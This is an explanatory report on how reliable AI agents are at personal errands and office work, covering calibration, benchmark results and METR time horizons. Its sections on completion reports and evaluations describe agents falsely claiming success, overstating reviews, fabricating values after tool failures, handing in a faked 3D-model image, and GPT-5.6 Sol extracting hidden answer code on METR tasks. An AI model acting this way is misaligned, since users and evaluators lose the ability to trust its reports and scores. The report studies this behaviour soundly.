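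- **Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it had succeeded.
- **Safety** is how often the agent broke rules and how much harm that could do. An AI model judged both from the record of the run.

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

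Over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and tiny ones on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but several did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task and don't always use the same one.

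Rule-following improved markedly. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a risk for anyone who gives an agent a payment card.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows the same pattern in the models added for the final version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, so the leading models at the end of the year could be better. The final version also corrects a formula that gave a task no credit for consistency unless all five attempts ended the same way, and it blocks several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers.

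The slow rise in reliability is partly due to how it is scored. Agents on the dashboard range from 17% to 80% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, nearly as high as the most accurate agent's 0.85, because it fails consistently. Every agent also scores high on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. The most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect overall score of 1, less than half the least reliable agent's shortfall of 0.31. The separate scores are more useful than their average to someone delegating an errand.

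### Won't better models fix this anyway?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, because one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify and the other on a different set every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would need no separate attention if models became capable enough to always succeed, since a perfect agent is consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they consider this irrelevant in practice. Today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

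For errands, the objection is stronger than this reply allows. Harder tests don't make it harder to order the weekly groceries, and as an agent's success rate approaches 100%, there is less room for inconsistency. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that ten attempts at an errand all succeed can be anywhere from 35% to 90%, depending on how much the failures cluster. At the 99.4% success rate that the flight requires, that chance is between 94% and 99.4%. Consistency therefore matters most at agents' current success rates, which are high enough to tempt people to use them but still mean several failures in a hundred attempts.

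### Checking only what the agent flags

Selective delegation means checking only the results the agent flags as doubtful. How well it works depends on two properties of the agent's confidence.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent says it is 90% sure about each of many errands, about 90% of them should have succeeded. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that gives 90% for every errand and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which ones to check. An overconfident agent can still be useful if it is reliably less confident about its failures, because the user can check the errands it was least confident about.

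Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, flags 80% of its failures and also flags 10% of its successes. Out of 1,000 errands:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Successes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

She checks 170 results instead of 1,000. Of the 830 she doesn't check, 20 are wrong, so the success rate among unchecked results rises from 90% to 97.6%. That is well above the break-even rate for groceries but below the rates for the tax return (98.5%) and the flight (99.4%).

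At the earlier costs of checks, repairs and losses, and assuming her checks catch every failure, she would spend an average of $1.87 per grocery order if she checked only the flagged orders, compared with $2.50 if she checked them all. For flights, checking only the flagged bookings would cost more, at $11.23 per booking compared with $5.50 for checking them all, because the few failures the agent doesn't flag are so expensive.

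A better agent that flagged its mistakes equally well would also be reliable enough for the flight. It would need to be correct about 97.2% of the time overall, instead of 99.4%, and about 93.4% of the time for the tax return. But agents may not keep flagging mistakes equally well as they improve, because the mistakes that remain could be the ones they don't notice.

Current agents don't flag failures nearly this well. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The flags in the example would score 0.85. The highest score on the dashboard is 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54.

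If an agent scoring 0.75 wrongly flagged 10% of its successes as failures, it could catch at most about 60% of its actual failures, and at least 4.7% of its unflagged results would be wrong. An agent scoring 0.54 could catch at most 18% of its failures, and about 9% of its unflagged results would be wrong, which is hardly better than having no flags.

Calibration has improved more. Recent Claude models especially give estimates closer to their true success rates, although every model was still overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination hasn't improved noticeably on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models. The researchers see some improvement on the airline tasks, but for most models, keeping only the most confident results was no better than keeping a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. These comparisons are rough because there were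 only 26 airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues relied on the agents' own ratings because ordinary users can't see inside the model. The harness could also find doubtful results in other ways, for example by having the agent choose a flight twice, independently, and alerting the user if the dates differ. This check would catch some of the random slips that Yagubyan found, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats every time, and it works only before payment.

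### When the agent says it's done

Most users will never see a confidence rating. They will see a message saying that the flight is booked, which may not be true.

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps where software can check what changed. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Some agents read information from the apps, changed nothing and reported the task as complete. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents tended to stop after a brief look. This is discouraging because most errands are easy.

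If an agent with a 90% success rate correctly reported only 24.2% of its failures, and never reported a success as a failure, about 7.8% of the results it called successful would be wrong. That is only slightly better than the 10% error rate a user would face by ignoring its messages. Asking a second AI model to review the work may not help much either, since the AI judges in the study tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done.

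On longer jobs, agents overstate their work in subtler ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. An agent preparing a tax return would make the same mistake if it skipped one bank's form and reported that it had reviewed them all.

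*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false or unsupported claims by type. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what it had achieved, most often by claiming that unfinished work was complete. One agent reported "All changes are in place" when it had updated one form on a page and missed the other controls. The 69.3% figure doesn't measure how often agents make false claims.

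Whether an agent reports a failure depends largely on whether it receives a clear signal that something went wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, they made up the missing value or invented a reason for not giving one. Nearly all of these cases occurred when the tool's response didn't indicate a failure. Agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report failure cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

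Circumstances can also make false claims of completion more common. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), they rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Errands often end with a step that another system has to finish, such as when the agent submits a booking request and the airline still has to issue the ticket.

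The harness can fix part of this without a better model by reporting a booking as complete only after it finds a ticket number in the airline's confirmation. This would expose a booking that never went through. To catch a ticket for the wrong month, the harness would also need to compare the ticket date with the wedding date.

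## How do agents perform on office assignments and physical housework?

The best AI agent now produces acceptable work on about two in five paid freelance projects, up from one in forty in October 2025. On long tasks in ordinary office software, which are closer to personal errands, the best agents score around 75%. Both figures are below the 90% needed for the groceries. Robots are much further behind on physical housework, but a good deal of running a household happens online and doesn't require them.

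### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an agent can finish a whole job that a client would pay a person to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and are worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects come from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and include building designs, animated videos and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article.

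The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's version, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, so a nearly finished building design gets no credit.

The results up to July 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

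| Date | Agent | Share automated | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise came from a change in the harness as well as from better models. In the July round, the harness included a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, which is affordable when the average project is worth about $600. A second agent could check personal errands too, but a user can check a flight herself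 for about $2.50, so the agent would have to cost less than that or catch mistakes she would miss.

A reviewing agent can also approve work that isn't good enough. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI evaluators in place of human ones, the AI evaluators put GPT-5.5's success rate nearly three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high, 新智元 reports. Even if they passed every acceptable project, at least about 60% of the projects they passed weren't good enough. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 handed in a fake picture of its model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model. Comparing the date on a ticket with the date in a request is much easier, so a reviewing agent should do better on errands than the AI evaluators did on these projects.

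### One research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests agents on the work of its own staff. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

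In November, six models again failed to meet the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Average scores were still high, at 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 82% for Fable 5.2. Missed requirements compound just as wrong steps do, so an agent with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

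Some of the mistakes would be hard for a user to notice. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. An agent booking a flight would make the same kind of mistake if it set a filter that hid every nonstop flight and then told the user there were none.

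Epoch's result also makes agents look slightly worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch removes tasks once agents can do them, only tasks that agents fail will remain.

The chart also shows how a task can pass from a person to an agent. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between abrupt surges in AI's abilities on a few tasks and continuous gains on many. Continuous gains can still feel abrupt to the person delegating. An agent's charts may improve a little every month, but people keep making their own until the agent's charts are good enough.

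### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how well its agents do tasks that its researchers assign them in their daily work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

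Success fell more slowly with task length than it would if agents were equally likely to fail at every point in a task. In that case, an agent that finishes 46% of tasks of one length should finish about 21% of tasks twice as long, but these agents finished 35%. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks may have been of a different kind.

The kind of task mattered more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Checking on a training run is somewhat like watching apartment listings or waiting for a fare to drop, which people already ask personal agents to do.

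The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so the doubling since March may be partly due to researchers learning which tasks to hand over, and not only to better agents. That would help people who delegate errands, because they can learn the same thing, but it would make the trend a poor basis for a forecast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, describes using an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. The published success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, and uncertain cases are failures more often than the others, the true rate is below 46%. The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a researcher to intervene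 at least once, so the agent hadn't done those tasks unsupervised.

### Why do the three results differ so much?

The headline results are 41.3%, zero and 46%, but they don't measure the same thing.

| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's staff tasks | OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Freelance projects | Regular staff work, minus a task that agents can already do | Whatever researchers choose to hand over |
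| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept the work | The work meets every requirement for an employee | The agent finishes without help |
| Who judges | People | People | An AI classifier, in the September report |

OpenAI's researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to botch, which raises the success rate, while Epoch dropped a task that was too easy, which lowers it. The OpenAI figure is closest to a user's experience, because users also choose which errands to delegate.

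RLI and Epoch also apply different standards. A grocery order resembles an RLI project, since a reasonable customer will accept a different brand of beans. The flight is more like Epoch's tasks, where missing one requirement can be enough to fail. Epoch's tasks also require the agent to gather its own context, whereas an RLI project comes with a complete brief. Personal errands are closer to Epoch's tasks here, because much of what the user wants is in old emails or in her head.

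Task length explains little about how often agents succeed. A typical RLI project takes a person at least three times as long as OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, yet the success rates are similar. According to 新智元, the RLI projects that took people longest weren't reliably the hardest for agents. A half-hour errand therefore isn't necessarily easier for an agent than a day of freelance work.

### Forms, calendars and spreadsheets

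Routine office tasks are a better guide to errands than building designs, because entering expenses is much like filling in a tax return and arranging a meeting is much like booking a dental appointment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the tedious jobs the model can take over. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

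Scores are similar on APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor in which agents use Google's office tools to do tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, and Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%. Most office errands are much shorter, so an agent should do better at a job like putting one meeting in a calendar. But neither test measures success rates on such small jobs, and 75% is still far from reliable.

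If an agent puts a meeting at the wrong time and two people waste half an hour each, the mistake costs about $19 at the $19 an hour used earlier. Checking the invitation takes perhaps a minute, or 32 cents, and correcting a mistake takes another minute. The agent therefore needs a success rate of about 98.3% before it makes sense to stop checking, which is nearly as high as for the tax return. More mistakes are acceptable on expense claims if the employer's accounts department reviews every claim anyway.

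The fastest-rising office scores may matter least for errands. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many RLI projects as Opus 5.5, but in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects no noticeable difference between them for most everyday purposes. He reserves Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. On APEX-Agents, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic built for harder work, although their margins of error overlap. More skill at work such as designing buildings won't help much with everyday errands if they fail because the agent misreads a calendar widget or doesn't know that its user hates early flights.

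Agents have also been worse at using a computer through its screen than at writing code. In January 2026, METR reported that time horizons, the lengths of task that agents complete half the time, were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. It attributed the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. The newer OSWorld scores suggest that agents have improved since then, but a model that writes excellent programs may still be unable to read an airline's seat map.

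### Making coffee and tidying up

Physical chores are harder still. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR gave this figure in passing, to show how much time horizons vary between kinds of work, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

If the same horizon applied to tidying a kitchen and the hazard rate were constant, a robot would complete a job that takes a person 20 minutes about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). If the hazard rate fell during the job as steeply as the Weibull curve fitted to METR's software tasks implies, the robot would succeed about once in 16 attempts. Both figures are rough because tidying isn't the same as making coffee, but even one in 16 is far too low for a robot that works while its owner is out.

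Newer models are much better at controlling robots. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that an Anthropic model completed a set of robot tasks 20 times faster than the previous human record. Robots controlled by Fable 5.2 have solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drawn a picture, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other general-purpose models and most of the AI systems that companies had built specifically to control robots.

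These results are impressive, but handling a bottle cap is only one step of a chore. Someone clearing up after dinner has to find the plates, scrape them, load them without chipping any, and decide whether to keep the leftovers. A demonstration video doesn't show how many attempts failed, and a robot's mistakes in simulation don't cause real damage, such as a flooded kitchen.

Remote operators make the abilities of home robots even harder to judge. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it offered to have an employee remotely guide the robot through chores it didn't know. A kitchen cleaned this way is little evidence of what the robot can do alone, because a person is supervising the work. A better measure for buyers would be the average number of hours the robot works in ordinary homes before a person has to step in.

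### Why chores are harder than clicks

Physical mistakes take longer to fix than online ones. An agent that enters the wrong date on a website can correct it in a few seconds if it hasn't paid yet. A robot that knocks over a bag of flour has to clean it up, and it may spread the flour around the house while trying to finish its original chore.

The damage can also be worse. Dropping a towel does no harm and breaking a mug costs a few dollars, but leaving a pan on a hot stove could burn the house down. So the break-even success rate varies widely between chores that look equally difficult. It may make sense to let a robot fold laundry unsupervised when it still drops one shirt in ten, but not to let it cook alone even if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. An automatic shut-off on the stove would reduce the fire risk more than a slightly better robot would.

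Homes also differ more from one another than websites do. A big supermarket's website shows all customers much the same checkout page, so fixing an agent's mistake there helps every user. Kitchens have different layouts, and their owners may move the saucepans, so a robot's success rate in a test kitchen is weak evidence of how well it will do in someone's home.

Finally, robots have less to learn from. METR notes that any task a computer can grade automatically can become a training exercise, and that AI companies train their models extensively on such exercises. Software can easily check whether a program runs or a basket matches a shopping list, but checking whether a bathroom is clean is much harder. A developer can also run thousands of browsers at once, while each robot wiping tables gains only one hour of experience per hour.

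The shortage of data may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If that carries over to housework, a robot may not need to practise every chore in every kind of kitchen. But breakages will be just as hard to undo, so owners will have reason to supervise robots for longer than shopping agents.

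### Household jobs that don't need a robot

Many jobs that people think of as housework are partly or entirely online errands.

| Household job | What an agent can do online | What still needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Choose recipes and order the ingredients | Cooking |
| Cleaning | Reorder supplies or book a cleaner | Cleaning |
| A leaking tap | Find a plumber and arrange a visit | The repair |
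| An unwanted parcel | Request the return and get the label | Packing it and dropping it off |
| Bills and school forms | All of it, if the accounts and forms are online | Usually nothing |

An agent can't scrub a bath, but it can hire a cleaner. Hiring someone may be the quickest way for a user to delegate a physical chore, and it depends on how well the agent handles bookings, not on progress in robotics. The loss from a mistake depends on what the user leaves to the agent. If it books her usual cleaner for Tuesday instead of Thursday, she loses a little time. If it picks a stranger and gives them the code to her front door, she could lose much more, so it is safer for her to choose the cleaner herself and let the agent arrange only the date.

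## How fast are agents improving, and at what level of reliability?

On software tasks, the best agents now succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person a full week. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023. But the groceries need a 90% success rate and the flight needs 99.4%, and nobody has measured the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time. For an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time, estimates of that length range from 25 seconds to 14 minutes, depending on which reasonable curve is used.

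### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

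METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

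Next, the agent attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to predict the agent's success rate from the length of the task. METR set out the formula in a March 2026 research note. Slightly rearranged, it is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

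Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from those two numbers:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an h of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These values correspond to a β of about 0.6.

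### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, measured by how long the task would take a person. It doesn't mean the agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, and an agent that runs all night may be stuck. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a year of weekly grocery orders would be 52 short tasks.

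On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

The person in the definition is unfamiliar with the job, like a new hire or a freelancer, whereas a user knows her own errands. She may need half an hour for her weekly groceries, but someone who has never seen her kitchen would take longer, and the agent's task is closer to that person's.

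### From three minutes to a working week

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models since 2023:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
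| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, found the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, doubling every 131 days by about 7, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

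Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. The revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. If those estimated times are consistently too long, the speed-up in 2025 was smaller than it looks, and if they are too short, it was larger.

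Still, agents have improved faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By March, she thought her software forecasts already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

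By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May it added the early Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't determine an upper limit on what the model could do, although the results looked roughly on trend.

Cheating made the next measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.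 An agent running an errand can cheat in a similar way, for example by inventing a phone number to get past a form that requires one.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier figures. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week takes about three doublings, and the two models are about a year apart.

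METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and so affect the growth rate too.

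### Why there is no 99% figure

METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%, because it estimates that 99% would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and its whole suite has 228. Passing all 300 would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's success rate is above 99%. The tasks need to be varied because a set of similar tasks, or hundreds of runs of the same few, could easily leave out the kind the agent fails.

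Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost flawless tasks. If 2% of them had a wrong answer key or instructions that nobody could follow, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. A few broken tasks would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

The published 80% figures can't fill the gap either. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't fit its upper end separately from the middle. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the whole curve can become shallower, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon even though it does no worse on any task.

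In the METR research note, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Altering the data so that it passed all of them lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better record, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to more than two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the entire curve. The curve is least accurate in describing such failures, which are mostly what someone handing over a half-hour errand cares about.

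### Calculating the 99% horizon anyway

It is still possible to assume a curve and see what it implies. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t/960). Setting that to 99% gives:

t = 960 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 960 × 0.0145 ≈ 14 minutes

With a Weibull curve, we raise the 0.0145 to the power 1/k. Zhao cites fitted values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. If k is 0.6, the result is 0.00086 and the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. If k is 0.9, the horizon is about nine minutes.

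With the steepness fitted to Opus 4.6, METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 25 seconds. The research note also includes a version in which all models share one steepness, which gives a horizon of about four minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 3.1 hours | 70 minutes | 4 minutes |
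| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6's steepness | 1.6 hours | 24 minutes | 25 seconds |

The longest estimate is about three times the shortest at 80% reliability, but more than thirty times the shortest at 99%. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for the flight than for the groceries.

The data don't settle which curve is right. METR compared several by hiding one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the hidden results. The logistic curve with a shared steepness did best, with the Weibull and most of the other logistic curves close behind. But with so few tasks, a curve could do well on this test and still be badly wrong at 99% reliability. The constant hazard rate looks the least likely of the four, since the fitted values of k are all below 1. The dispute over what happens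 to the hazard rate within a task doesn't affect this calculation, because a horizon describes a mixture of tasks regardless of what gives the curve its shape.

A 99% horizon of 25 seconds applies to a task drawn at random from all those of a given length, but someone who orders from the same shop every week is repeating one task. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, although six or eight attempts are too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 90% one. An agent may almost always get a weekly grocery order right long before the average half-hour task reaches 99%.

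### Is 99% improving as fast as 50%?

METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If β in the formula stays the same from one model to the next, the horizon at every success rate is a fixed fraction of h, so all the horizons double together.

Agents' success rate on an errand of fixed length might improve more slowly than you would expect from the growth in their time horizon. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task (a constant hazard rate), each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks. If the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, as it does with a Weibull k of 0.6, each doubling cuts the failure rate by only about a third. Raising the success rate on the same errand from 90% to 99% would take 3.4 doublings in the first case and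 5.6 in the second, or about 15 months and two years respectively at 131 days per doubling.

There is also some evidence that β has changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but a year later Opus 4.6's was only about a tenth as long. Over that year, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. If the 99% horizon fell behind in the same way, unsupervised errands would be further off than the headline trend implies.

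This comparison is less damning because METR changed its tasks and corrected its fitting method between the two measurements. A few failures on easy tasks can also make Opus 4.6's curve too shallow. Fitting the same steepness to all models raises Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to about an hour and a half, but this method assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow in proportion, so it can't be evidence that they do.

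Slips on trivial tasks are a separate worry, because they may not become rarer as agents learn to do harder things. One curve in the METR note caps success at 99.5% however short the task, a figure loosely based on how often people botch trivial jobs. An agent with that cap could barely meet the 99.4% threshold for the flight, since random slips alone would use up most of the 0.6% failure rate it allows. A harness that compares the ticket with the request before paying would catch some of those slips, so the whole system could have a higher cap than the model.

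*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, comparing METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on agents doing the work of the companies' own staff. METR has no published horizon for many recent models, so forecasters estimate one from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At an 80% success rate, those estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data for the same model, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The estimate for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

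Some of the gap could come from tasks that no agent could have finished, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Researchers give agents vague requests and jobs that turn out to be impossible, and METR takes care to exclude both. If such tasks made up a fifth of the total, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. But including them makes the internal data more realistic for someone delegating errands, because real errands also involve sold-out flights and shops that block agents.

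Real work seems to make every horizon much shorter without changing the ratios between them very much, although two ratios are thin evidence for this. In OpenAI's internal data, agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably around two and a half hours, roughly twelve times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon.

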